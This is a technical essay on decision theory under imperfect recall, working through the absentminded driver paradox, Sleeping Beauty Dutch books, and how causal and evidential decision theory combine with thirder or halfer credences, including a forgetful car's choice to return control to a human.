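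In the reasoning behind 4/9, the driver applies *b* to a later exit, as an EDT driver would, but works out their location from *c*, as a CDT driver would, so the reasoning is neither CDT nor EDT. Schwarz's draft paper *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) treats the fixed credence of 3/5 as a mistake, since someone who would use *b* at both exits should calculate the credence from *b* as well. Fixing the credence is not a mistake if the driver's present choice controls everything from here on and nothing before. Much of the argument since has been about whether a driver could have that kind of control.

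### Replies from the 1997 symposium

The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the paradox in 1997 with a set of replies. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny any inconsistency. On their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do at that exit. The driver knows that the same reasoning will take place at the other exit but can't control its outcome.

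If the probability of continuing at the other exit is held at 2/3, leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing from the first exit leads home with probability 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. Continuing from the second is worth 1. Overall, continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. The two actions are tied, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Aumann and colleagues repeat in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, that what is optimal in the planning stage is also optimal on the road.

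Piccione and Rubinstein had already described this approach in their original paper, where they called it "modified multiself" and credited discussions with Aumann and the economist Roger Myerson. They don't accept that it is the only correct one. Aumann and colleagues had dismissed the idea that a driver at one exit can control the choice at the other as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that it would take a mysterious process to convince a driver that a change of mind now is a one-off and no evidence about what they will do when identical circumstances come up again.

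This is in effect an evidentialist's complaint about CDT, although neither side describes it that way. They also insist that the paradox is strongest when the driver has no coin. Aumann and colleagues had expected them to agree that this case was not particularly interesting. CDT gives no stable advice in that case, as the failed test above showed, so setting the case aside helps the causal reply a good deal.

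Itzhak Gilboa removes the forgetting by replacing the driver with two agents, each equally likely to be the one who arrives at the first exit, and each taking the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. But the game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, because the pair gets home whenever the one who continues goes first, and no absentminded driver can achieve that. Piccione and Rubinstein find it hard to believe that any driver would think of themselves as two such agents.

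Joseph Halpern suggests that a driver who reviews the plan should assume that this is the first exit, because the first opportunity to change the plan arises there. The driver then faces the same calculation as in the bar and keeps to 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this reasoning infers the driver's location from a wish to change the plan but infers nothing from a wish to keep it, even though a driver who has just confirmed the plan may well have confirmed it once before. Halpern and Pass later used a similar idea in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* to build an equilibrium concept for forgetful players, who choose their strategies before the game and are then committed to them.

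Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, considers ordinary forgetting, where all the credence rules agree and the only dispute is which decisions change together. A player can stop at once and take 3, or enter a game of chance with 2 in hand. She sees which of two equally likely outcomes occurs and can then keep the 2 or give it up to choose between left and right. By the time she makes that choice, she has forgotten the outcome. Left pays 5 after the first outcome, right pays 6 after the second, and the wrong choice pays nothing. Her best plan, worth 4 on average, is to keep the 2 after the first outcome, but give it up after the second and choose right.

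Suppose the first outcome occurs. The plan is inconsistent by Piccione and Rubinstein's standard, because she would now rather go on and choose left for 5. Battigalli argues that she could not arrange this. When she comes to choose, she will believe that she has followed her plan, infer that the second outcome occurred, and choose right. So she should keep the 2. He proposes that someone reviewing a plan may change the present action and what she would do at points the plan never reaches, but must take the rest of the plan as given.

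Every ex ante optimal plan passes this weaker test, but some inferior ones do too. The player could instead go on after the first outcome, keep the 2 after the second, and choose left. That plan is worth only 3.5, but she can't improve it by changing only one decision.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept Battigalli's test for a team whose members can't communicate. But they describe an officer in the field who can tell the artillery whether to open fire without being able to explain the enemy's position. A person might likewise forget a long report but remember the decision it led to. A standard decision tree doesn't show whether an order can be passed on without the reasons for it, unless the modeller adds the order to the tree.

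Piccione and Rubinstein's last argument also depends on what the decision tree includes. In it, a program at each exit computes the driver's policy and asks for confirmation. Typing Y carries out the policy. Typing N replaces the program with one that continues with a fixed probability *p*\* at this exit and any later one, without asking again. If the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and the driver believes they typed Y at any earlier exit, typing N looks better for every *p*\* between 0 and 2/3. The only recommendation that never gives the driver a reason to type N is 4/9.

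But this question gives the driver a new option, because typing N leaves a trace that lasts until the next exit. If *p*\* = 1/3, the driver's expected payoff in advance is 4/3 from always typing Y, 1 from always typing N, and 1.375 from typing N at random a quarter of the time. So a driver using this program should sometimes want to type N, even by the ex ante standard. This doesn't count against 2/3 in the original problem, where there is nothing to type.

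### The driver under four pairings

We can work out the four combinations of credence rule and decision rule in full. In each, the driver knows the payoffs, can choose a coin with any bias, and tosses it separately at each exit.

**CDT with GT.** A driver who expects to continue with probability *p* has a visit frequency of 1 + *p*, and so credence 1/(1 + *p*) in the first exit and *p*/(1 + *p*) in the second. Leaving pays 4 at the second exit and nothing at the first, so it is worth 4*p*/(1 + *p*). Continuing from the first exit is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, and continuing from the second is worth 1. Weighted by the credences, continuing is worth

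(4 − 3*p* + *p*)/(1 + *p*) = (4 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*).

The two are equal when 4 − 2*p* = 4*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3. The driver prefers to continue when *p* is below 2/3 and to leave when it is above, so *p* = 2/3 is the only ratifiable policy.

**EDT with GDH.** The driver reaches the first exit whatever the policy, so the reach probability is 1. The credence in each complete course of events is therefore its probability in advance: 1 − *b* for the disastrous area, *b*(1 − *b*) for home and *b*² for the motel. The expected value of policy *b* is 4*b*(1 − *b*) + *b*², the same formula as in the bar, so the driver again chooses *b* = 2/3.

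**EDT with GT.** The courses that lead home and to the motel each contain two visits, so GT doubles their weight and divides everything by 1 + *b*. The value of *b* becomes

(8*b*(1 − *b*) + 2*b*²)/(1 + *b*) = (8*b* − 6*b*²)/(1 + *b*).

The formula is twice the ex ante value divided by the visit frequency. Near *b* = 2/3 the ex ante value is almost flat, so lowering *b* slightly barely reduces the numerator while shrinking the denominator. The formula's slope is zero when 3*b*² + 6*b* = 4, which gives *b* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. This policy has an ex ante value of about 1.28.

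**CDT with halving.** Here the driver splits the credence in each course evenly between its visits. The second exit appears only in courses with total probability *p*, so it gets credence *p*/2 and the first gets 1 − *p*/2. Leaving is worth 2*p*. Continuing is worth

(1 − *p*/2)(4 − 3*p*) + *p*/2 = 4 − 4.5*p* + 1.5*p*².

At *p* = 2/3, leaving is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so the ex ante optimal policy isn't ratifiable. The two are equal when 3*p*² − 13*p* + 8 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is (13 − √73)/6, about 0.74. This driver gives too little weight to the second exit and so continues too often, but the loss is small because the policy is still worth about 1.32 ex ante.

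| Reasoning at the exit | Chance of continuing | Worth in advance | Worth as judged at an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with GT | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| EDT with GDH | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| EDT with GT | 0.53 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| CDT with halving (even split) | 0.74 | 1.32 | 1.49 |
| GT credence kept fixed while the policy changes here and later | 0.44 | 1.19 | 1.64 |

The driver's estimate on the road, in the last column, is a poor guide to the policy's value in the column before it. EDT with GT makes the driver most optimistic on the road, but the result is worse than with either matched pairing. Even CDT with GT, which recommends the right policy, overstates its value, because GT weights each course by the number of exits the driver reaches, and here every course with a payoff above zero reaches both. Grove and Halpern drew attention to this overstatement in the symposium. Their driver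 would accept 4/3 in the bar as a fair price for giving up the trip but would refuse it at the first exit, despite having learned nothing unexpected. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), accepts that the driver's evaluations change between the bar and the road but argues that the danger of abandoning the adopted strategy is only apparent.

One can also defend 0.53 as a reasonable change of mind. Piccione and Rubinstein offer a second motivation for GT, in which the agent starts with equal credence in each moment of a course of events and then conditions on being at a decision point. For the driver, seeing an exit rules out having already turned off towards the disastrous area. If that is real information, it isn't surprising that a driver who has it prefers a different policy. But the driver gets this information on every trip, and acting on it in this way does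 worse on average than keeping to the plan, so it is of no use to a designer who judges by ex ante utility.

### Where Schwarz's answers differ

Schwarz derives the same two EDT results in the 2008 draft, 0.53 for the thirder and 2/3 for the halfer, and concludes that to apply decision theory to this case "one better be a halfer". This doesn't follow if the only requirement is to recommend the right policy, since CDT with GT also recommends 2/3. But Schwarz also wants the calculation at the exit to give every policy the same expected payoff as the calculation in the bar.

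This matters if the choice of coins is limited. Suppose the driver has only a fair coin and may toss it just once at each exit. In advance, tossing it has an expected value of 1.25 and is the best option. EDT with GDH also recommends tossing. If a CDT driver with GT credences expects to toss the coin, continuing has an expected value of 2 and leaving has an expected value of 4/3, so the driver prefers to continue without tossing. "Always continue" and "always leave" aren't ratifiable either, so this driver has no stable option.

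Schwarz has a further doubt about the solution from Aumann and colleagues. At 2/3 the driver is indifferent between all coins, so what makes them so sure that they will use the 2/3 coin at the other exit? As Piccione and Rubinstein report it, Aumann and colleagues' answer is that the driver can coordinate only at the planning stage. The driver chooses 2/3 in the bar, and the calculation on the road merely gives no reason to change it. (The draft also says that the method has no solution if the first exit pays 1 instead of 0. This is a slip. Leaving is then worth (1 + 4*p*)/(1 + *p*), which equals the value of continuing at *p* = 1/2, and 1/2 is also the best policy in advance.)

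The sharpest difference is over CDT with halving, where Schwarz finds no stable coin. Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, a blog post, works through the problem with a payoff of 1 for home and 0 for everything else. The disagreement turns on how likely a halfer should think it is that a coin will land "continue" at the first exit. The 0.74 above takes the coin's physical chance, *b*. But a halfer's credences don't fit that. Before considering location, the halfer has credence *b* that the first toss lands "continue", and half of this belongs to being at the second exit already. Given that this is the first exit, the credence that the toss lands "continue" is therefore

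(*b*/2)/(1 − *b*/2) = *b*/(2 − *b*).

For a coin with *b* = 0.74, *b*/(2 − *b*) is only about 0.59. The formula makes no difference to a driver who continues or leaves without tossing a coin, since it gives 1 when *b* is 1 and 0 when *b* is 0. So with the original payoffs, the two actions are still equally good at *b* = 0.74, where each is worth about 1.49. But tossing the coin is now worth only 1.32. The driver therefore prefers either action to tossing the coin, and once they settle on one, the other looks better. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by defining the value of a randomised choice as the average of the values of its actions, which makes the coin worth 1.49 too and 0.74 ratifiable.

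In later work Schwarz concludes that the four combinations have four different solutions, although two of them recommend the same number above. This is partly because a solution, in his sense, includes the driver's state of mind as well as the coin. An EDT halfer strictly prefers the 2/3 coin to all others. A CDT thirder who expects to use that coin is indifferent between all coins, and would be just as stable if undecided between several whose average bias was 2/3. The other reason is the halfer's *b*/(2 − *b*), which leaves the CDT halfer with no coin worth tossing.

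Schwarz also assumes that the driver is certain to choose the same way at both exits, and this affects a driver who has no coin and can't decide. Let *c* be the driver's credence, at an exit, that they will continue. If they will leave, this must be the first exit, and they would also leave at the second if they reached it. If they will continue, they may be at either exit, with credence *c*/2 for each. Continuing is then worth 4(1 − *c*) + *c*, or 4 − 3*c*, and leaving is worth 2*c*. The two are equal at *c* = 4/5, not at 2/3. A driver with a coin may continue at the first exit and leave at the second, which is the only way to get home. An undecided driver has no such chance, because they will do the same thing at both exits whichever way they decide.

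## Bets offered at each awakening

The absentminded driver's payoff depends on the combination of choices at two exits. The problem is simpler if each decision has its own payoff and the total is their sum, as when someone offers the agent a bet each time it wakes. The forgetful car faces this kind of bet whenever it considers returning control to a human.

Suppose that, at each emergency, handing back the wheel gains *g* if the driver is careful and loses *L* if the driver is careless, while keeping it counts as 0. As before, careful drivers cause one emergency, careless drivers cause two, and there are equally many of each. In advance, a policy of always handing back is worth ½*g* − ½ × 2*L*, so the designer wants it only if *g* exceeds 2*L*. The four pairings value it as follows:

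| Pairing | Value of handing back, as judged in an emergency | Hands back if |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with GT | ⅓*g* − ⅔*L* | *g* > 2*L* |
| EDT with GDH | ½*g* − ½ × 2*L* | *g* > 2*L* |
| CDT with halving | ½*g* − ½*L* | *g* > *L* |
| EDT with GT | ⅓*g* − ⅔ × 2*L* | *g* > 4*L* |

Both matched pairings use the designer's threshold. CDT with halving gives up the wheel when *g* is between *L* and 2*L*, although it should keep it. If *g* is 3 and *L* is 2, for example, it loses an average of ½ per car. EDT with GT keeps the wheel when *g* is between 2*L* and 4*L*, although it should give it up. If *g* is 6 and *L* is 2, it misses an average gain of 1 per car.

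The gap widens with the number of emergencies. If careless drivers cause *n* of them, the right threshold is *nL*, but CDT with halving uses *L* and EDT with GT uses *n*²*L*. At ten emergencies, CDT with halving sets the threshold ten times too low, and EDT with GT sets it ten times too high.

### Hitchcock's bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers often treat vulnerability to one as a sign that something is wrong with the agent's beliefs. In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock used a Dutch book to argue that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. A bookmaker offers her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. These are the stakes as Briggs presents them, where ε is a tiny sum that makes each bet slightly better than fair to someone with credence 1/2:

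| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −15 + 2ε | 15 + ε |
| Bet at each awakening | 10 + ε | −10 + ε |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

If the coin lands heads, Beauty loses 15 on the Sunday bet and wins 10 at her only awakening. If it lands tails, she wins 15 on the Sunday bet and loses 10 at each of her two awakenings. She ends up about 5 poorer either way.

The waking bet is the same choice the car faced, with *g* just above *L*. Judged in advance, a policy of accepting it is worth about ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5. The Sunday bet is fair by itself, so the waking bet accounts for the whole expected loss. The Sunday bet only makes the loss the same for heads and tails. A designer who judges by ex ante utility would object to the waking bet even if there were no Sunday bet.

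A thirder who bets according to her credence refuses the waking bet, which she values at about ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 10 = −10/3. To risk 10 at each awakening, she would need to win at least 20 on heads. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006), confirm that the bookmaker can't guarantee her a loss with bets on those terms. Suppose the waking bet wins 2*x* on heads and loses *x* on tails, and the Sunday bet loses *y* on heads and wins *y* on tails. Her total is 2*x* − *y* on heads and *y* − 2*x* on tails, and these can't both be negative.

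### What the bookmaker may know

A Dutch book that relies on deception is not evidence against someone's beliefs. Suppose you have credence 1/2 in rain tomorrow and would pay 5 for a ticket that returns 10 if it rains, or for one that returns 10 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who knows tomorrow's weather can sell you whichever ticket will lose. You lose for certain, but only because you didn't know how the bookmaker was choosing.

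Halpern's proposed Dutch book against thirders fails. The Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and the Monday bet loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails, with a little added to each. Together they lose about 5 however the coin lands, and a thirder who didn't know what day it was would take the second. But if the bookmaker comes only on Monday, Beauty can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her credence in heads rises to 1/2 and she declines. If the bookmaker also comes on Tuesday, she wins the second bet twice after tails and finishes about 5 ahead. Conitzer makes the same point about attempts to exploit the thirder's apparent violation of Reflection.

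Hitchcock avoids this problem by having the bookmaker take the same drug as Beauty and wake on the same schedule. The bookmaker then knows no more than she does and has to offer the same bet at every awakening. Briggs thinks the condition should instead be that Beauty knows when the bookmaker will offer each bet and on what terms, since an ignorant bookmaker could mislead her by accident.

### The evidentialist's reply

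The philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out in 2002 that a halfer falls for this kind of book only if she follows CDT. Under EDT, accepting the bet now implies accepting it at the other awakening too, if there is one. An EDT halfer therefore values the waking bet at

½ × (10 + ε) + ½ × (−20 + 2ε) = −5 + 1.5ε,

and refuses it.

Under CDT, any loss at the other awakening is the same whether Beauty accepts now or not, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Accepting is better than refusing by exactly ε, even if she is certain that she will accept both times.

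In *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, Draper and Pust (2008) also find serious reasons to doubt Hitchcock's argument, and they construct another Dutch book that avoids those problems. As Conitzer describes it, the bookmaker sells Beauty one bet on Sunday and another on Monday, after she learns what day it is. The target is Lewis's version of halving, in which her credence in heads then rises to 2/3.

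For example, Beauty might be offered a bet on Sunday that loses her 12 on heads and wins her 14 on tails. At credence 1/2 in heads, it is worth 1 to her. On Monday she is offered a bet that wins her 10 on heads and loses her 16 on tails. At credence 2/3 in heads, it is worth ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 16 = 4/3. She accepts both bets and loses 2 whichever way the coin lands.

The Lewisian halver knows that it is Monday when she takes the second bet, and she takes it only once. CDT and EDT therefore value it equally, so she is vulnerable under both theories. Thirders and double halvers have credence 1/2 in heads at that point, so they value the bet at −3 and would refuse it.

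Hitchcock's bets still guarantee a loss for a double halfer who follows CDT, even if the bookmaker offers no bet on Sunday. The bookmaker can offer the waking bet first and then, after telling her it is Monday, offer the bet meant for Sunday. Her credence in heads is 1/2 both times, so she accepts both bets. If the coin lands tails, she also accepts the waking bet on Tuesday, and her totals are the same as before.

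### Briggs's bets and a proof of safety

Briggs adds a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. The Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. The waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails, again with small sweeteners. Beauty loses about 5 after heads, and after tails she loses 15 and wins back only 5 twice. But an EDT thirder expects to win the 5 twice if the coin landed tails, and also gives tails a credence of 2/3, so for her the waking bet is worth

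⅓ × (−20 + ε) + ⅔ × (10 + 2ε) = 5ε/3.

Accepting this bet is like keeping the wheel when *g* is 20 and *L* is 5, just where EDT with GT would switch.

This is how each pairing values the two waking bets, leaving out the sweeteners except where they decide the matter:

| Pairing | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with GT | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| EDT with GDH | −5 | −5 |
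| CDT with halving | just above 0 | −7.50 |
| EDT with GT | −10 | just above 0 |

The matched pairings refuse both. Briggs proves that this holds for a whole class of bets. For each way *w* that the world might be, let P(*w*) be the agent's credence in *w* before it considers its location, *n*(*w*) the number of points in *w* where it might now be, and *X*(*w*) the payoff of accepting the bet once. An agent bets at what Briggs calls thirder odds if it accepts exactly those bets for which the sum of

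P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) × *X*(*w*)

over all *w* is positive.

A CDT thirder has credences proportional to P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) and counts the payoff once, while an EDT halfer has credences P(*w*) and counts the payoff *n*(*w*) times. Their expected payoffs differ only by a positive scaling factor, so they accept the same bets.

To show that no Dutch book can be made against such an agent, Briggs imagines a second agent who bets only once in each possible world, at ordinary odds, with payoffs scaled up by the expected number of awakenings. Any Dutch book against the first agent would provide one against the second. But in 1973 Paul Teller published a proof that no Dutch book can be made against an agent who, like the second, bets once and updates by conditioning.

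The sum is also, up to a positive factor, the total payoff the agent's designer would expect in advance from the agent accepting the bet. If every bet the agent accepts has a positive expected total, so does the whole collection, which therefore can't lose in every outcome.

The class of bets is fairly narrow. The payoff must depend only on what the world is like, so a bet that today is Monday doesn't qualify. The agent must face the same bet at all points it can't tell apart, and be certain that it will respond the same way each time. Accepting must not be evidence about the outcome of the bet, and must have no effects other than the payoff. Conitzer calls a problem additive if its payoffs add up across awakenings. The absentminded driver's problem isn't additive, because leaving at the first exit removes the second decision. The car's problem isn't additive either if handing back the wheel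 affects whether there will be another emergency. EDT also needs a limit on which choices count as evidence about which others, since Conitzer constructs a Dutch book against EDT agents who treat their choice at one awakening as evidence about their choices at merely similar ones.

Beauty doesn't have to value every unit of money equally. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, considers bets whose size depends on her current wealth, and shows that she maximises its expected growth rate if she has a thirder's credences and follows the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for choosing what fraction of one's wealth to stake. Suppose she can stake a fraction *f* on tails at even odds each time she wakes. She loses the stake once after heads and wins it twice after tails, so the expected logarithm of her growth is

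½ log(1 − *f*) + ½ × 2 log(1 + *f*).

This is highest at *f* = 1/3, the stake the Kelly formula gives for credence 2/3 in tails. For credence 1/2, the formula gives a stake of zero. Abramowitz concludes that halfers are vulnerable to Dutch books and thirders are not. However, an EDT halfer who maximises log wealth uses the same expression and also stakes 1/3, so the result supports credence 1/3 in heads only for an agent that evaluates one awakening at a time.

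### Paying for accurate reports

Briggs has a parallel result for accuracy scores, which uses the same squared penalties as the earlier calculation for Beauty and extends it to any number of possible worlds. Let *x* be the agent's credence in a world *w*. If the agent adds the penalties from all its awakenings, the expected total is lowest when *x* equals P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) divided by the sum of the same product over all worlds, which is the thirder's rule. Averaging the penalties within each world removes *n* from the calculation, and the best *x* is then P(*w*), the halfer's rule.

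Briggs recommends adding for CDT and averaging for EDT because a good scoring system shouldn't reward agents for reporting credences they think are wrong. Suppose the researchers charge Beauty the sum of her penalties. An EDT halfer then does best by reporting 1/3, which minimises the expected total, although she believes 1/2. If the researchers charge the average instead, a CDT thirder sees only half of the usual penalty at stake in each tails awakening. She expects her present report to cost

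⅓(1 − *x*)² + ⅔ × ½*x*²,

and does best by reporting 1/2, although she believes 1/3.

The result therefore doesn't independently support either credence, because one has to choose a decision theory before the score. It also means that a designer who trains a forgetful system on the sum of its errors should expect it to report 1/3 under either matched pairing, and can't tell from the report which credence the system has.

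### Whether a bet reveals a credence

Hitchcock's conclusion about belief depends on the assumption that Beauty should bet in line with her credences. Bradley and Leitgeb agree that she should bet as though heads had probability 1/3, but deny that she should believe it. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight and offers you a bet on heads. All the money is real if the coin landed tails and forged if it landed heads, but neither you nor the bookmaker can tell which. Your credence in heads should still be 1/2, but you should refuse the bet at any odds because you could lose real money and could win only worthless notes.

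Another of their cases is closer to Sleeping Beauty. After tails, you receive two real offers of an even bet on heads, one after the other. After heads, one offer is real and you hallucinate the other. You can't tell a real offer from a hallucinated one or the first from the second, so each of the four possibilities has probability 1/4. With a stake of *s*, you lose *s* by accepting either offer after tails, win *s* by accepting the real offer after heads, and neither win nor lose by accepting the hallucinated one. The expected value of accepting is −*s*/4, so you should refuse even though your credence in heads is 1/2.

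Bradley and Leitgeb say that just replacing the hallucination with sleep and adding amnesia turns their example into Sleeping Beauty. In both cases, whether a bet exists depends on the outcome of the event it is about, and the agent can't tell that outcome from the offer.

These examples show that betting odds and credences can differ, but they don't establish that Beauty's credence is 1/2, because a thirder can accept everything in the hallucination case. There are two offers after heads and two after tails, so GT also gives heads 1/2. Someone who learned that the present offer was real would rule out one of the four possibilities and lower their credence in heads to 1/3. The thirder will say that Beauty is in that position because she can tell that she is awake. Draper and Pust also find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing.

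Their account of why Beauty should refuse also has a gap. They add the value of the Monday bet, which they put at zero, to that of the Tuesday bet, which always loses. But an awakened halfer gives heads-and-Monday credence 1/2 and each tails awakening 1/4, so a single even bet is worth ½*s* − ¼*s* − ¼*s* = 0 to her. She can get a negative value from these credences only by counting both tails bets whenever she accepts one, and that is evidentialist reasoning.

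### Whether losing is irrational

Schwarz offers CDT halfers a different defence in the blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (2008), arguing that they do lose money but aren't irrational. The argument compares Beauty to someone playing a game with a clone. Each player gets a box that contains 60 if a coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. Players may open their own box and keep what is inside, but each player pays 40 for every empty box that either of them opens.

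Whatever the clone does, opening your box improves your expected payoff by 10. If you both follow CDT, you both open, and each of you has an expected loss of 10. If neither of you opened, you would each get 0. Suppose you are also offered a side bet that costs 65 and pays 140 on tails. It is worth buying, since its expected profit is 5, but if you buy it and you both open your boxes, you lose 5 for certain. Beauty faces the same payoffs if she buys the side bet on Sunday and then, each time she wakes, pays 40 for a bet that returns 100 on heads.

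In Schwarz's view, the CDT player has made no mistake, because neither player's choice could make both of them keep their boxes shut. Given that the clone opens, refusing to open would raise the player's expected loss from 10 to 20. Beauty likewise controls only the bet she is currently being offered.

This is a reasonable defence of Beauty, who has to treat her choice at the other awakening as fixed. It does not apply to a designer, who chooses the rule for every awakening at once and pays for all the losses. The designer can keep CDT and prevent these losses by using GT for the credences.

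### A recent case against CDT

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, the March 2026 defence of 1/2, accepts that a CDT halfer would take Hitchcock's bets and an EDT thirder would take Briggs's. It gives three reasons for rejecting CDT in this problem and concludes that Beauty should follow EDT, in which case thirders are the ones open to a Dutch book.

The first objection is about timing. CDT normally applies when the other relevant facts are already settled, but if today is Monday, which halfers and thirders both think is more likely, Beauty hasn't yet made her Tuesday decision. This objection is weak, because CDT considers what a choice can affect, and a choice may be as unable to affect a future decision as a past one. The drug ensures that on Tuesday Beauty won't remember what she did on Monday.

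The paper also denies that the loss is certain. If Beauty expects to accept the waking bet every time, accepting now is worth −5 + 1.5ε and refusing is worth −5 + 0.5ε, both of which are negative for small ε. A rational Beauty who foresaw this would refuse to join the experiment, or demand that the researchers stop it as soon as she heard about the second bet. But Hitchcock's problem doesn't include the option to leave, and the system in a car has no way to do so. If Beauty would pay to avoid her own future choices, that suggests her rule for making them is bad by the standard she uses on Sunday.

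The paper's last case has a hundred awakenings after tails. Beauty is more likely to vary her decisions over so many awakenings, so the assumptions behind CDT should fit better. Yet a CDT halfer who keeps accepting the bet loses about 985 after tails, while an EDT halfer still refuses it. The calculation is right, but the loss comes from combining CDT with a credence of 1/2 in heads. A thirder in this version has credence 1/101 in heads, so under CDT she also refuses.

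None of the three reasons gives 1/2 with EDT an advantage over 1/3 with CDT, since Beauty refuses both Hitchcock's and Briggs's waking bets under either pairing. The paper's own position is less secure than either pairing, because it rejects double halving in favour of Lewis's version. A Beauty who followed it would accept both of Draper and Pust's bets and lose money, even if she followed EDT.

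## Causal decision theory with generalised thirding

CDT with GT gave the designer's answer both for the absentminded driver and for bets at each awakening, although payoffs work quite differently in the two problems. Both results follow from an identity that links how much an agent using CDT with GT expects from taking an action once with how much the designer gains by making that action slightly more likely.

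### The identity

Suppose an agent faces the same choice twice, doesn't remember the first time, and wins a prize of 1 only if it chooses action *a* both times. If it chooses *a* with probability *p*, its ex ante expected utility is *p*². Raising *p* by a small amount ε changes this to

(*p* + ε)² = *p*² + 2*p*ε + ε².

If ε is 0.001, the last term is only a millionth, so the designer gains almost exactly 2*p* per unit of added probability.

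At either visit, a CDT agent holds its other choice fixed. Choosing *a* now wins the prize with probability *p*, so it is worth *p*. The agent visits the information set twice, so the designer's rate of gain is 2 × *p*.

The same relation holds in any tree. Suppose the designer moves a small probability ε from action *b* to action *a* at one information set. At each visit, the agent then has a chance ε of taking *a* where it would have taken *b*. It might switch more than once in a run, but the chance of that is of order ε², so the designer can ignore it.

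Let V(*h*, *a*) be the expected payoff of taking *a* at decision point *h* and following the old policy from then on. The agent reaches *h* with probability P(*h*) and switches there with probability ε, so the switches at *h* change the ex ante expected utility by

ε × P(*h*) × (V(*h*, *a*) − V(*h*, *b*)).

The total change is the sum of these terms over all points in the information set. Under GT, the agent's credence that it is at *h* is P(*h*) ÷ *F*, where *F* is the visit frequency, so P(*h*) is *F* times that credence. Substituting this into the sum gives a total change of

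ε × *F* × (EU(*a*) − EU(*b*)).

Here EU(*a*) is the average of V(*h*, *a*) over the points in the set, weighted by the GT credences. A CDT agent with those credences assigns this value to *a*.

The identity is shorter if the probability of each action counts as a separate variable, as in the usual mathematical treatment:

rate at which ex ante utility rises with the probability of *a* = *F* × EU(*a*).

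Piccione and Rubinstein used this relation in a 1997 proof, and Tewolde and colleagues state it as a lemma. They add that the rate is zero if the agent's policy never leads to the information set.

### Why the credences must count visits

When the designer changes a probability very slightly, the change hardly ever affects more than one action in a run. The agent has the same small chance of switching actions at every visit, so a switch is more likely in a run with many visits. Given that a switch occurs, the probability that it occurs at *h* is P(*h*) ÷ *F*, which is the GT credence. CDT then evaluates the effect of changing one action while all the others stay the same, which is what the designer needs to know.

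Halving gives the wrong weights for this purpose. If a course of events contains four visits, the designer counts four opportunities to switch, each weighted by the full probability of that course. A halfer divides that probability among the four visits, so each gets a quarter of the weight it should have.

Tewolde and colleagues explain the identity by comparing CDT with EDT. When an EDT agent changes its policy slightly, the CDT value multiplied by the visit frequency gives the dominant effect of the change. For a large change, it can be badly wrong. In their newer work, they write the CDT estimate of a different policy as a straight-line extrapolation from the current one. In the prize example with *p* = 1/2, the current policy is worth 0.25 and the slope is 1, so the estimate for always choosing *a* is 0.75, but the true value is 1.

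### Optimal policies and ratifiable ones

Every ex ante optimal policy is therefore ratifiable. Suppose a policy sometimes takes action *b* at an information set the agent may visit, although *a* has a higher value there under CDT with GT. By the identity, the designer could raise the ex ante expected utility by moving a little probability from *b* to *a*, so the policy was not optimal. This is why the driver's two actions have equal value at an exit under the best policy.

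Piccione and Rubinstein proved this result. Oesterheld and Conitzer went further and described all the ratifiable policies in their 2022 working paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* As Cooper and colleagues restate the theorem, a policy is ratifiable exactly when the rate of gain from shifting it towards any single action is zero or negative.

Tewolde and colleagues then showed that the ratifiable policies are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points of the designer's problem. KKT points, a standard idea in optimisation, can be pictured on a hillside with a fence across it. They are the places where the slope gives a climber no reason to move, either because the ground is level or because the fence blocks the way up. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) uses KKT points to define equilibrium for CDT players with imperfect recall.

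For a policy, the constraints are that no probability is below zero and that the probabilities at each information set add up to 1. The KKT conditions then require that, at each information set, all the actions the policy uses have the same rate of gain and no unused action has a higher one. Dividing these rates by the information set's visit frequency gives the test for ratifiability. If the visit frequency is zero, all the rates are zero, so neither test rules out any action there.

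These are called first-order conditions because they involve only the slope, which is zero at the top of a hill but also at the bottom of a valley and on a mountain pass. In the prize example, "always *b*" is ratifiable even though it is the worst possible policy. An agent that expects to choose *b* at the other visit gets nothing whatever it does now, so it has no reason to change. The designer would gain *p*² from any positive *p*, but the slope at *p* = 0 is zero. Tewolde and colleagues give a similar example in which the agent must take two different actions in a row to win 5, and an agent that always takes a third action has no reason to stop.

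A policy can also be ratifiable but bad without any absentmindedness, like "always left" in the two-choice tree.

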